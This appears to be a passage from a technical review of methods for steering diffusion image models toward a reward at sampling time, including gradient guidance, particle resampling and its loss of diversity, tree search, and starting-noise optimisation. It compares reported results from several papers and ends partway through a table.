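Most of the evidence on real pictures is illustrative. Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX.1-dev on a few prompts, made four images per condition and compared them by eye. One reward, blueness, is the average blue value minus the average red and green values. Another, masked brightness, is the average brightness inside a circle minus the average outside it.

| Reward | Subject | Plain guidance | With damping |
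|---|---|---|---|
| Blueness | Fox | Fur lost its orange | Orange fur, blue sweater and background |
| Blueness | Artist by candlelight | Blue image without the artist or candles | Very blue, with artist and warm candlelight |
| Masked brightness | Welder | No welder | Bright circle and a welder |
| ImageReward | Archaeologist with a brush | Unnatural scene, no brush | More natural scene with a brush |
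| ImageReward | Outdoor market | Brighter lamps, rest washed out | More even brightness and colour |
| ImageReward | Miner in a split scene | One dramatic scene | Dramatic scene, still split |

These pictures show that guidance can raise a reward by removing what the prompt requested, but they can't show how often this happens or how much variety is lost. The archaeologist is a weak example because some of the unguided pictures had the same faults.

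Damping also changed the overall strength of the guidance. The damped welder run used λ = 100 and V = 0.01, which keeps λₜ near 33 for the first half of sampling and below 50 until the last tenth. The constant-strength runs for that prompt used 100 and 50, so a constant 33 might have preserved the welder too. Lower strength can't explain the market result, though, because the damped λₜ never fell below about 67 there, while plain guidance used 50.

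The only FLUX experiment with a table of scores used the "ECLIPSE" sign reward, with 20 images per condition. The results are the same vision-language model's probability that the sign was clear:

| Method | Single image | Best of 2 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| One ending | 0.626 | 0.761 | 0.901 |
| Eight endings | 0.776 | 0.851 | 0.910 |
| One ending, damped | 0.826 | 0.863 | 0.914 |

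Plain guidance lowered the probability it was supposed to raise, although the error bars just overlap. The lower reward looks more like a failure to optimise than reward hacking, which is how Dandapanthula and Boffi describe it. With 16 candidates, all four methods were equal within the error bars. Selection accounted for nearly all the improvement on this prompt. An unguided image took 7 to 15 seconds and a one-ending guided image took 11 to 23, so two unguided attempts took little more time than one damped image. They also scored slightly higher on average.

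### What the Gaussian results leave unproved

The closed-form formulas assume a Gaussian base distribution, a quadratic reward, and a base model that makes no errors. Real images form many irregular clusters, and there is no theorem for how much a learned scorer would shrink each one. In a simulation with a double-peaked reward, the shortcut again packed samples too tightly, and damping only partly corrected this. The image experiments did not measure diversity, so the predicted loss of variance remains untested on images.

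The theory also doesn't directly explain the blueness and brightness cases. Both rewards are linear in pixel values, and the shortcut is exact for a linear reward on a Gaussian. The damage must therefore come from something outside the Gaussian model, such as the irregular shape of the image distribution or the decoder that turns FLUX's latents into pixels. The implementation also differed from the theory by guiding only five of the 28 steps and rescaling each gradient to length one.

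### When exact tilting is possible

A better approximation may not always exist. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies which rewards allow efficient sampling from the exact tilt when a program can query a perfect base model at any noise level.

Linear rewards are easy. If r(x) is the dot product of x with a fixed vector v, and λ = 1, the tilted model needs only the base model's own output at a shifted input. In terms of the gradient of the log density at noise level t,

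tilted gradient at x = v/√αₜ + base gradient at (x + v(1 − αₜ)/√αₜ)

This needs no scorer gradient and no predicted ending. Blueness would qualify for a model that works directly on pixels.

Exact guidance is also easy for some quadratic rewards. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) notes that for linear and quadratic rewards, the tilted denoiser can be written in terms of the original one at shifted inputs. The reward −λ‖x − a‖², for example, acts like a second noisy observation of the picture, centred on a. A program can combine this observation with the current noisy picture and run the base model on the result at a lower noise level. Exact guidance therefore takes little compute for the same reward that makes the plug-in shortcut collapse.

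Exact tilting can become intractable once a quadratic penalty is stronger in some directions than in others. Moitra and colleagues prove this for a penalty along a single direction, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Their proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The base model assigns each number to a group at random, which is easy to sample. The reward strongly penalises the squared difference between the two sums. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution puts more than 99% of its probability on equal splits, so a method for sampling from it would also solve the partition problem.

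Quadratic rewards that favour large values along a few directions are tractable, but without a limit on the number of directions they become hard too. The partition proof needs penalties that can be exponentially large. It doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the penalty, although Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists. If the standard conjecture about NP holds, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast and accurate for every reward and base model, but they don't show that tilting FLUX toward an aesthetic reward is hard.

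In a follow-up paper, Moitra and colleagues measure closeness to the base model by Wasserstein distance instead of KL. Wasserstein distance depends on how far each sample moves, so the best approach is to draw a sample from the base model and move it to a nearby point with a higher reward. This is tractable for concave rewards, including the single-direction penalty that was hard under KL.

But the easier target can cause drift. In the paper's example, the base distribution has two equal clusters at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward is highest at 2. The KL tilt keeps both clusters near where they were and leaves about 11% of the samples in the left one. The Wasserstein version moves the left cluster to 0, where the base density is about 30 times lower than at the peaks. If the clusters were mugs and glasses, half the outputs would be in-between objects that the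 base model rarely makes.

### Guidance through the noise

Ordinary gradient guidance shifts the mean of each denoising step, but another group of methods leaves it alone. Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, point out that, from the network's side, the shift looks like a change in the noise:

apparent noise = random noise + (guidance strength / σₜ) · reward gradient

Unlike Gaussian noise, a reward gradient usually has a spatial pattern. After several guided steps, the partly denoised image may be unlike anything the network saw in training, making the network's predictions unreliable. This problem is separate from the plug-in bias. Exact guidance also shifts the mean, but the shift would be harmless with a perfect network and very small steps.

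NoiseTilt first makes the gradient resemble noise. It divides the gradient into tiles, sorts the values within and across tiles, and clips any value outside the range that Gaussian noise would almost always occupy at that rank. It then restores the original order and repeats the process on transformed versions of the gradient. The sampler mixes the result w with fresh noise ε and leaves the predicted mean unchanged:

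new noise = √ρ · w + √(1 − ρ) · ε

The weight ρ sets the strength. Hwang and colleagues tested this on FLUX with 45 animal prompts and the aesthetic score as the reward, and compared it with diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a standard method that shifts the mean. One of the scorers they held back for checking was VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. Each run took 25 evaluations, so the rows with 500 evaluations also include best-of-20 selection.

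| Method | NFE | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 6.03 | 1.05 | 0.964 |
| Best-of-n | 500 | 6.73 | 1.14 | 0.960 |
| DPS with best-of-n | 500 | 6.76 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| NoiseTilt | 25 | 7.45 | 1.26 | 0.973 |
| NoiseTilt with best-of-n | 500 | 7.97 | 1.17 | 0.961 |

DPS raised the aesthetic score barely more than selection did, and its ImageReward was lower. A single NoiseTilt run beat both on every score shown. Since ImageReward and VQAScore also rose, the aesthetic gain probably didn't come only from exploiting an error in the aesthetic predictor. Adding selection to NoiseTilt raised the aesthetic score further but lowered the other two, which is an early sign of over-optimisation.

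None of these scores measures whether the pictures became more alike, which could happen because the gradient fixes w for a given partial picture. Only ε is then random, so the step's random variance falls by the fraction ρ. The combined noise can still resemble the noise the network was trained on while the range of possible final pictures narrows. Generating pictures from several seeds for each prompt would show whether this happens.

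## Resampling a population of partial images

Gradient guidance steers each picture separately. Particle methods denoise several pictures, called particles, together and, at chosen steps, copy the promising ones and drop others. Statisticians call this sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). With unlimited particles, SMC samples exactly from the reward-tilted distribution, but many image experiments use only four or eight. With so few, repeated copying often leaves every picture in the batch descended from the same starting noise.

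### One round of resampling

The program starts with K particles of pure noise and denoises them as usual between checkpoints. At each checkpoint it takes four steps:

1. Score every particle's Tweedie estimate, which gives a predicted reward r̂.
2. Give each particle the weight exp(λ × change in r̂ since the last checkpoint).
3. Draw K particles with replacement, in proportion to the weights.
4. Continue denoising with fresh noise, so that copies of one particle drift apart.

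The weights are multiplied together along a path, so each one uses the change in r̂ rather than r̂ itself. The changes add up to the finished picture's reward, which makes the product exp(λ · r(x)), as the tilted distribution requires. If a program used r̂ itself at each of five checkpoints, a picture whose predicted reward stayed constant would get a total weight of exp(5λ · r), as if λ were five times larger. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) found a mistake of this kind in an algorithm from Uehara and colleagues' tutorial, which biases the samples even with unlimited particles.

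Other choices of step weights can have the same product. Singhal and colleagues call the general approach Feynman–Kac steering, after Feynman–Kac models, which multiply a random path's probability by a series of positive factors. Some particle methods also push each particle along the reward gradient. They multiply the particle's weight by the ratio of the step's probability under the base model to its probability under the guided sampler. With enough particles, this corrects the bias from this gradient guidance.

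### Four cups, one ancestor

Suppose λ = 1 and four particles, A to D, start from the coffee prompt. A is turning into a white mug, B into an espresso glass, C into a wide bowl and D into an enamel camping cup. The copies in the table come from one plausible set of random draws.

| Round | Ancestors | Predicted rewards | Change | Chance per place | Copies drawn | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
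| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | the same | 38%, 28%, 19%, 14% | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | A, A, B, C | 1.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | +0.4, −0.1, +0.2, −0.1 | 33%, 20%, 27%, 20% | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | A, A, A, B | 1.6, 1.5, 1.0, 1.2 | +0.2, +0.1, +0.1, +0.3 | 26%, 23%, 23%, 28% | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 4.0 |

After three rounds, all four particles descend from A, although the scorer never gave it a large advantage. In round 3, the espresso glass had improved the most and was the most likely to fill each place, but it still had a 27% chance of filling none of the four.

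Resampling can narrow the population even without a reward. If the four particles always have equal weights, each has a 32% chance of getting no copies in a given round. After five rounds, there is a 58% chance that all four share one ancestor. This narrowing is purely diversity collapse, because equal rewards give no reason to favor one particle over another.

Pictures that share an ancestor can still differ. Copies made early have many noisy steps left in which to diverge, while copies made after the layout has settled will differ mainly in detail. A run that resamples until the last few steps can therefore return four slightly different pictures of the same cup.

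### Effective sample size and lineage count

The usual warning sign in SMC is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ Wᵢ²

where the Wᵢ are the weights, scaled to add up to 1. It equals K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the example it stays between 3.5 and 4 while the number of ancestors falls from four to one. Resampling makes the weights equal again, so four copies of one particle also get an ESS of 4. ESS shows how uneven the next draw will be, but not how much earlier draws have already removed.

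A lineage count does show this, because it counts the original particles that still have descendants, and that number never rises. A program can slow its fall by resampling only when ESS drops below a threshold and carrying the weights forward otherwise. With a threshold of 2, the program would have skipped the first draw in the example and kept the camping cup.

### Why the guarantee needs unlimited particles

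With unlimited particles, mistakes in the predicted rewards cancel. If the scorer gives the camping cup's blurry estimate too low a reward at the first checkpoint, camping cups become rarer, but some remain. When the estimate improves, r̂ rises and the remaining cups get large weights, which restore their share. The final distribution depends only on the rewards of the finished pictures.

With four particles, resampling may leave no camping cups to reweight. Fresh noise can change the remaining cups, but late in sampling it is very unlikely to turn a mug into a camping cup. Early resampling is especially risky because the least reliable scores cause the most lasting losses. Jain and colleagues found that Tweedie estimates are close to random at high noise levels.

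High-reward pictures may also be missing from the start. Suppose one picture in a thousand is of a kind that scores so well that it should make up half of all samples from the tilted distribution. Four unguided particles have about a 0.4% chance of including one. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) notes that the number of particles needed can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the sampler's distribution and the target. At a divergence of 6.9 nats, the exponential is about 1,000.

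They argue that even perfect guidance at later steps couldn't make up for a poor set of starting noises. This claim is too strong for a memoryless sampler, whose finished pictures don't depend on the starting noise. It is more convincing for models that take only a few steps, such as FLUX.1-schnell, which they tested, because the starting noise determines much of the picture in those models.

### Drawing copies more evenly

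Part of the loss comes from how the program draws the copies. The example used multinomial resampling, which fills each of the K places with an independent draw. Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *VASR*, attribute much of the collapse in particle methods to this rule and use systematic resampling instead. Systematic resampling gives each particle a segment of a line of length K. The segment's length m is the number of copies the particle should get on average. The program then places K evenly spaced marks on the line, shifts them all by the same random amount, and gives each particle one copy for every mark in its segment.

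A particle with m = 2.84 always gets two or three copies. The variance of the number of copies is

multinomial: m · (1 − m/K)

systematic: f · (1 − f), where f is the fractional part of m

With K = 4 and m = 2.84, the variance is 0.82 under multinomial resampling and 0.13 under systematic resampling. The systematic variance never exceeds 0.25, while the multinomial variance of a dominant particle grows with K.

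Systematic resampling also preserves variety more directly, because any particle with m of at least 1 is certain to survive. It would have kept the espresso glass, which had m = 1.13 in round 3. In a large population with equal weights, multinomial resampling drops about 37% of the particles in one round, while systematic resampling drops none. However, a particle with nearly all the weight will still take nearly every place under systematic resampling.

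VASR sets m in proportion to the particle's current weight times exp(r̂). After each draw, it divides the particle's weight by m, so the next round depends on the change in predicted reward, as in the example. Shekhar and colleagues derive this rule by minimising the variance that the remaining random steps add, assuming that this variation scales with exp(r̂). Compared with allocating copies by exp(r̂) alone, the rule cut their estimate of that variance about eightfold and nearly halved the final MMD on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 particles.

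They then compared the two ways of drawing copies, using 2,000 particles, λ = 1 and the same expected number of copies for each particle. Systematic resampling kept about 1.5 times as many lineages. Their lineage count is the number of particles that leave at least one copy in a single round, so it is much higher than the number of starting noises still represented at the end.

In another CIFAR-10 test, Shekhar and colleagues used only systematic resampling and raised λ from 1 to 15. The average lineage count fell from about 1,500 to 1,000, and FID worsened from about 0.40 to 1.65. At about λ = 4, the lineage count had fallen to that of multinomial resampling, and the FID was similar too. They conclude that the number of surviving lineages explains most of the difference between the two rules.

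The λ test is weaker evidence than it looks, because raising λ also changes the target. The reward was the log probability of a class, so the target at λ = 1 is ordinary pictures of that class. A picture that the classifier recognises with 99% confidence gets 1.1 times the weight of one at 90% when λ = 1, and 4.2 times the weight when λ = 15. Even a perfect sampler at λ = 15 would therefore produce a narrower set than the real pictures, with a worse FID. The comparison at λ = 1 is cleaner because only the resampling rule changed.

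### High reward with low diversity, and the reverse

Shekhar and colleagues also compared VASR with five other methods on generating chosen classes of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Every method used λ = 1, a million network evaluations and a base model that takes no class label. In the even/odd task, the reward accepted either any even digit or any odd digit. The twisted diffusion sampler (TDS) and Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS) combine resampling with gradient guidance. DPS uses guidance alone, and DTS is the tree search of Jain and colleagues.

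| Method | MNIST FID | MNIST diversity | Even/odd diversity | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 log reward | CIFAR-10 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 1.008 | 0.487 | 0.491 | 0.256 | −0.273 | 0.531 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 0.037 | 0.457 | 0.456 | 0.241 | −0.181 | 0.517 |
| TDS | 0.101 | 0.429 | 0.430 | 0.418 | −0.043 | 0.486 |
| DAS | 0.030 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.205 | −0.537 | 0.532 |
| DTS | 0.019 | 0.494 | 0.616 | 0.180 | −0.301 | 0.540 |
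| VASR | 0.015 | 0.495 | 0.616 | 0.132 | −0.205 | 0.541 |

These FIDs are far too small to be on the usual scale with 5,000 pictures, so they are comparable only with each other.

TDS had the highest reward on CIFAR-10, but also the lowest diversity and the worst FID. In the sample pictures, the cars from TDS and Feynman–Kac steering were nearly identical. The high reward doesn't mean that TDS samples better, because the target at λ = 1 includes cars with only moderately high classifier scores, and a sampler that leaves them out gets a higher average reward but matches the target less accurately.

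DPS failed differently from TDS, with CIFAR-10 diversity close to the best in the table but an FID almost twice VASR's. Shekhar and colleagues found that it produced pictures outside the base model's range, so some of their variety came from errors. On MNIST its FID was 67 times VASR's, although the standard deviation across runs was 4.2, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of that average. FID alone would rank both methods as poor without showing that TDS had lost diversity while DPS had drifted from the base model.

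The even/odd task should raise diversity, since five digits are acceptable instead of one. It did for DTS and VASR, but not for the three older particle methods. Lineage collapse may have limited those methods to too few digits, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DPS does no resampling and its diversity hardly rose either.

VASR led DTS by 0.048 on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.036 over five seeds, and the two had the same FID on the even/odd task. VASR had a larger advantage in speed, running about 66 times faster at the same number of evaluations. This is because its particles run in parallel, while each round of tree search depends on the previous one.

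Shekhar and colleagues report that sorting the particles before the draw improved FID from 0.27 to 0.24. But they sort by a ratio that their own allocation makes equal for every particle, so sorting should have no effect. The improvement may be due to chance, which is a reason to be cautious about other small gaps.

### Copying only the leader

For text-to-image generation, Shekhar and colleagues switched to a variant called VASR-MAX, which favours the top particle far more strongly. Their equation and algorithm define it differently. In the equation, the particle with the highest weighted score gets all K places, which leaves one lineage after a single round. In the algorithm, every particle that survives the draw keeps one place, and only the extra copies go to the top scorer. If the draw gives two places to A, the top scorer, and one each to B and C, the equation would fill all four places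 with A, while the algorithm would change nothing.

Shekhar and colleagues tested VASR-MAX on Stable Diffusion 1.5, keeping only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. On 45 animal prompts, Feynman–Kac steering reached higher aesthetic scores, but they judged its pictures over-optimised and those from VASR-MAX more faithful to the prompt. This is surprising because VASR-MAX selects more aggressively, copying only the highest-scoring partial image.

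Their explanation is that intermediate scores are too noisy for proportional copying. To show this, they took 40 particles for the prompt "A brown colored giraffe.", finished each one ten times and scored the results with ImageReward. Scores from the same particle had a standard deviation of about 0.14 to 0.20, while the particles' average scores ranged from −1.0 to −0.2, a gap at least four times as large. Particles with similar averages are therefore hard to rank, but good particles can still be distinguished from bad ones.

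Noise also makes the highest estimate less trustworthy. Among 40 equally good particles with independent errors, the highest estimate is on average about 2.2 standard deviations too high. Proportional copying would spread that risk across several particles.

A simpler explanation is that VASR-MAX optimises less. Once most particles are copies of one picture, the later rounds choose among similar candidates, so they are less likely to find a picture that scores well only because of the scorer's errors. This fits the lower aesthetic scores but doesn't explain the results with ImageReward on another set of prompts, where VASR-MAX scored up to 1.6 times as high as Feynman–Kac steering. The judgement about over-optimisation is based on sample pictures, so a fairer test would compare the two methods at equal aesthetic scores, using a scorer that neither had optimised.

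Since the user gets only one picture per prompt here, the lost lineages matter less than they would in a batch of four.

### Raising the reward's weight gradually

DAS, the test-time alignment method of Kim and colleagues, reduces early mistakes by giving early scores little influence. It multiplies the predicted reward at step t by

λₜ = (1 + γ)ᵗ − 1, up to a maximum of 1

where t counts steps from pure noise. With γ = 0.008, the multiplier is 0.08 after 10 steps, 0.49 after 50 and 1 after about 90. With γ = 0.024, it reaches 1 after about 30 steps. Kim and colleagues recommend a low γ. Their proof supports this gradual approach, called tempering, but only by showing that an upper bound on the sampling error for large populations is no higher with it.

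The experiments give stronger support for tempering. When the aesthetic predictor was the reward, SMC without tempering ended with low ImageReward scores even with 32 particles, while SMC with tempering scored well on both the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward with only four or eight. Tempering also kept the partial images closer to the latents that the base model normally produces.

DAS resamples only when ESS falls below a threshold, and its resampling scheme is less random than multinomial resampling. But in the MNIST comparison, the diversity of its samples was almost identical to that of Feynman–Kac steering. If the comparison kept those settings, less random resampling alone isn't enough to preserve diversity.

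On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic predictor or PickScore as the reward, DAS reached rewards similar to or higher than those of fine-tuned models. Its LPIPS diversity and truncated CLIP entropy stayed near those of gradient guidance methods, which gained much less reward. DAS also preserved scores on HPSv2 and ImageReward, which it did not optimise, better than fine-tuning did.

The clearest figures come from a harder test that limited each method to 1,024 queries of the aesthetic predictor. The methods had to learn a substitute scorer from the resulting scores and optimise that instead. SEIKO, the comparison method, fine-tunes the generator. "UCB" and "bootstrap" are two ways of estimating how uncertain the substitute scorer is.

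| Measure | DAS, UCB | SEIKO, UCB | DAS, bootstrap | SEIKO, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 6.77 | 6.88 | 6.73 | 6.51 |
| LPIPS diversity | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| CLIP entropy | 41.1 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 40.4 |
| ImageReward | 1.25 | −0.31 | 1.27 | −1.01 |
| HPSv2 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

DAS kept far more LPIPS diversity at a similar aesthetic score. Its LPIPS score of 0.65 to 0.66 is about what Lee and colleagues measured for the unsteered model in a separate experiment. The gap in CLIP entropy is less consistent, at 2.6 nats for the UCB versions but only 0.2 for the bootstrap versions. The comparison shows that DAS preserves more variety than this kind of fine-tuning, but not how close DAS came to the tilted distribution.

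### Particles against independent candidates

Best-of-n keeps every candidate independent until the end, so it is the natural baseline for testing whether resampling justifies the loss of lineages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward. GenEval checks whether the objects, colours and positions in a picture match the prompt.

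| Method | Particles or candidates | ImageReward | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 0.233 | 0.428 | 0.246 |
| Best-of-n | 4 | 0.750 | 0.599 | 0.267 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.261 |
| Best-of-n | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| Trust-region method | 4 | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

Feynman–Kac steering was slightly worse than best-of-n on all three scores at both sizes. With so few particles, each early copy of a partial image replaces an independent candidate with a variant of another in the batch, so the final choice is among fewer distinct images.

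The same paper has a more favourable result for text. Its base model starts from a fully masked passage and fills in words over 200 steps. The reward favoured fluent text, measured by low perplexity, meaning that another language model assigns the words high probability. Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 are the shares of single words, word pairs and word triples that are distinct.

| Method | Particles or candidates | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
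|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 104.4 | 0.594 | 0.919 | 0.941 |
| Best-of-n | 48 | 44.1 | 0.532 | 0.852 | 0.904 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 16 | 43.1 | 0.528 | 0.849 | 0.905 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 48 | 36.7 | 0.520 | 0.831 | 0.888 |
| Trust-region method | 16 | 29.8 | 0.488 | 0.774 | 0.833 |

With 48 particles, Feynman–Kac steering cut perplexity by almost two thirds and lowered Dist-3 by only 6%, though Dist-1 fell by 12%. With 16 particles, it had almost the same fluency and variety as best-of-48, so resampling did not visibly reduce diversity more than selecting for fluent text did. Some loss of variety is intended, since predictable text tends to reuse common phrases. Dist scores are based on word counts, so many passages telling the same story in different words could still score as diverse.

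### Looking ahead before copying

Resampling loses lineages because the weights are uneven. If every particle followed exact guidance, the weights would be equal and the program would never need to copy or drop particles. Several methods try to approach this ideal.

Wang and colleagues train a small network to estimate how promising each partial picture is, while the generator's weights stay fixed. Early estimates can be badly wrong, so they limit the KL distance that each update can move the sampler toward the target. They meet this limit by raising all the weights to a power between 0 and 1. For example, if one of four particles has 71% of the weight and the other three share the rest equally, a power of 0.5 reduces its share to 48% and raises the ESS from 1.9 to 3.1.

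This trust-region method got the highest ImageReward in the image table, using two rounds of four particles. But it scored lower than best-of-eight on GenEval and HPS, and it produced the least varied text. More efficient steering apparently increased reward without increasing variety.

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues look one step ahead instead of training a network. Their method proposes several next states for each particle, and the average weight of these proposals determines how often the particle is selected. In the "fully adapted" version, a particle selected twice can continue as two different proposals, whereas ordinary resampling copies the same state twice. They tested it on the same kind of text model, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. With four particles and eight proposals each, 40% of passages were toxic, compared with 25% for ordinary SMC and 2% for best-of-n.

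Another approach avoids competition between particles altogether. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, show SMC returning almost identical pictures for "a photo of a yellow bird and a black motorcycle". Their method, LiDAR, first makes a few quick pictures for the prompt, in as little as three steps each, and scores them. It then denoises new pictures from independent noise and pulls them toward the high-scoring quick pictures and away from the low-scoring ones. If xᵢ is a quick picture and σₜ is the noise level, the push is

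Σ (vᵢ − uᵢ) · xᵢ / σₜ²

Here uᵢ measures how likely the current partial picture is to be a noisy version of xᵢ, scaled so that all the uᵢ add up to 1. Multiplying each uᵢ by exp(λ · rᵢ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives vᵢ. The push needs no gradient of the scorer. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, LiDAR was 9.5 times faster than a recent gradient method at the same GenEval score.

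LiDAR has no lineages to lose, but it may reduce diversity in another way. At high noise levels, a partial picture could be a noisy version of almost any quick picture, so the uᵢ are nearly equal and every seed gets about the same push. If forty images of coffee cups share three quick pictures, the best of the three may influence all forty. Making new quick pictures for each seed would reduce this risk but take more computation.

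Diffusion Tree Sampling keeps the branches that SMC would drop. Jain and colleagues estimate the value of a partial picture from those of its continuations:

value = (1/λ) · log(average of exp(λ × value of each continuation))

With λ = 1 and two finished continuations scoring 0 and 2, the value is 1.43. If a third scores 3, the value rises to 2.25. A camping cup that looked bad at first can therefore get a higher value when the program revisits its branch. Particle methods become more accurate by adding particles to one run, while tree search also improves by reusing earlier runs.

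Oh and colleagues' method, PATHS, looks for better starting noises before SMC begins. It runs four random searches over the starting noise, each with the reward divided by a different number (1, 2, 4 or 8). The searches with weaker rewards move freely between layouts, while the one with the full reward refines its current layout. PATHS regularly tests whether to swap the current noises of neighbouring searches. It always swaps them if this gives the higher-reward noise to the search with the stronger reward, and sometimes swaps them otherwise.

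Oh and colleagues tested PATHS on prompts that specify an exact number of objects, using FLUX.1-schnell and 1,000 reward evaluations per run. On the harder prompts, PATHS had an average counting error of 1.7, compared with 3.1 for DAS and 2.5 for picking the best of four separate searches. On the easier prompts, its error was 0.96, worse than the 0.64 of an ordinary search without swaps. ImageReward scores, which weren't used for steering, improved on both sets of prompts. None of these scores measures variety. PATHS takes all its starting particles from the search with the full reward, so they may already resemble one another before the first resampling step.

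## Optimising the starting noise

PATHS and the other noise searches change the starting noise at random and keep the changes that score well. Noise optimisation instead uses the gradient of the reward to calculate how to change every number in the noise. It can find images that random draws would almost never produce, including some outside the base model's range. Much of the research is therefore about keeping either the noise typical of a random draw or the images typical of the base model.

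### Gradient ascent through the sampler

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, treat the whole sampler as one function M that turns noise z into a finished picture. Their method, DNO, starts from random noise and repeats

z ← z + step size × gradient of r(M(z))

Each repetition needs a complete generation and a backward pass through it. With a deterministic sampler, z is the starting noise, which for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 16,384 numbers. Tang and colleagues use a stochastic sampler with 50 steps and also optimise the fresh noise at each step, so there are about fifty times as many numbers to adjust. The reward rises faster this way. Its highest reachable value can't be lower than with the deterministic sampler, because one choice of the fresh noise reproduces that sampler's path.

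Gradients can explode or vanish as they pass back through many steps. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using models that generate an image in one step. Fifty rounds of gradient ascent take 20 to 50 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for an earlier method on a 50-step model. ReNO also works on FLUX.1-schnell, which has 12 billion parameters, so Ma and colleagues' objection that noise optimisation is too computationally demanding for large models no longer holds for one-step generators.

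### Beyond the reach of best-of-n

A simple case shows how much further a gradient can go than random draws. Suppose the reward depends on the noise only through its component along one fixed direction. Over random draws, this component has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the best of 256 draws averages about 2.8. A noise vector with 16,384 entries has a length of about 128, so a gradient can raise the component from 0 to 10 by turning the vector 4.5 degrees toward the fixed direction. Best-of-n would need about 10²³ draws to find a value that high.

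The n-times bound on best-of-n therefore has no counterpart here. Tang and colleagues prove that every sufficiently small gradient step raises the average reward unless the gradient is already zero, but their basic objective has no λ and no term that keeps samples close to the base model. In the earlier Gaussian example, with base mean 0, base variance 1 and the best score at 1, suppose the generator returns its noise unchanged and the step size is 0.1. Each step then moves every sample a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. After five steps the mean is 0.67, the same as for the exact tilt at λ = 1, but the variance is 0.11 instead of 0.33. After twenty steps the variance is about 0.0001.

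Real rewards have many local peaks, which should slow this collapse. In a two-dimensional test by Tang and colleagues, the base model drew points from a ring and the reward had many peaks. After 100 steps, the points had gathered at peaks all around the ring. By analogy, forty images of coffee cups might keep their forty different scenes while each moves toward its nearest high-scoring version.

### Typical noise

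Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In the first, a shortcut in the scorer raises the score while the pictures still look like the base model's, and in the second, the pictures fall outside the range of what the base model produces. They attribute the second kind partly to unusual noise. The network was trained with Gaussian noise, so it can make large errors on inputs that Gaussian sampling almost never produces.

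A Gaussian noise vector with 16,384 entries nearly always has a length between 126 and 130. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but random draws never land near it because almost all the volume is further out. Typical noise also has no visible pattern, since neighbouring values are independent. Optimisation can change the noise's length and introduce patterns. Tang and colleagues rewarded brightness for the prompt "black duck", and the image showed a white duck after 50 steps.

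ReNO adds a penalty on the length of the noise. It maximises the reward plus a small multiple of

K(z) = (d − 1) · log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

where d is the number of entries. K is the log likelihood of the length, up to a constant, and it peaks at √(d − 1), which is about 128 here. ReNO also combines four scorers and clips the gradient. The clipping is a loose limit. With the published step size and momentum, the noise could still move a distance of about 200, while two independent noise vectors are typically 181 apart. The optimised pictures do keep many details of the originals, so the real movement is probably much smaller.

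*CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) uses the same length penalty but clips each scorer's gradient separately, which matters because the gradients differ greatly in size. In the first round, the average gradient from VQAScore was 16 times as long as that from the Human Preference Score. Without separate clipping, a black dog and a brown cat in one picture had the right colours but looked waxy and anatomically wrong. CARINOX also optimises five starting noises and keeps the best picture.

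DNO's penalty tests more than length. The program shuffles the entries of z, divides them into m short vectors zᵢ of length k, usually 2, and computes

M₁ = ‖average of zᵢ‖ and M₂ = ‖average of zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

For true Gaussian noise, both values should be near zero. Known inequalities put upper bounds on the probability that such noise gives values this large. The penalty is based on the logarithms of these bounds, averaged over many shuffles.

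A vector can pass the length test and still be very atypical. If every entry is 1, the length is exactly 128, but the average entry is far from that of random noise, which would be within about 0.02 of zero. DNO's penalty detects this, but it doesn't detect a random vector whose entries have been sorted to fade smoothly from high values at the top to low values at the bottom. The penalty averages over random shuffles, which discards the order of the entries, so the sorted vector gets the same penalty as the original.

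| Noise | Length penalty (ReNO, CARINOX) | DNO penalty | Typical of the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random noise | Passes | Passes | Yes |
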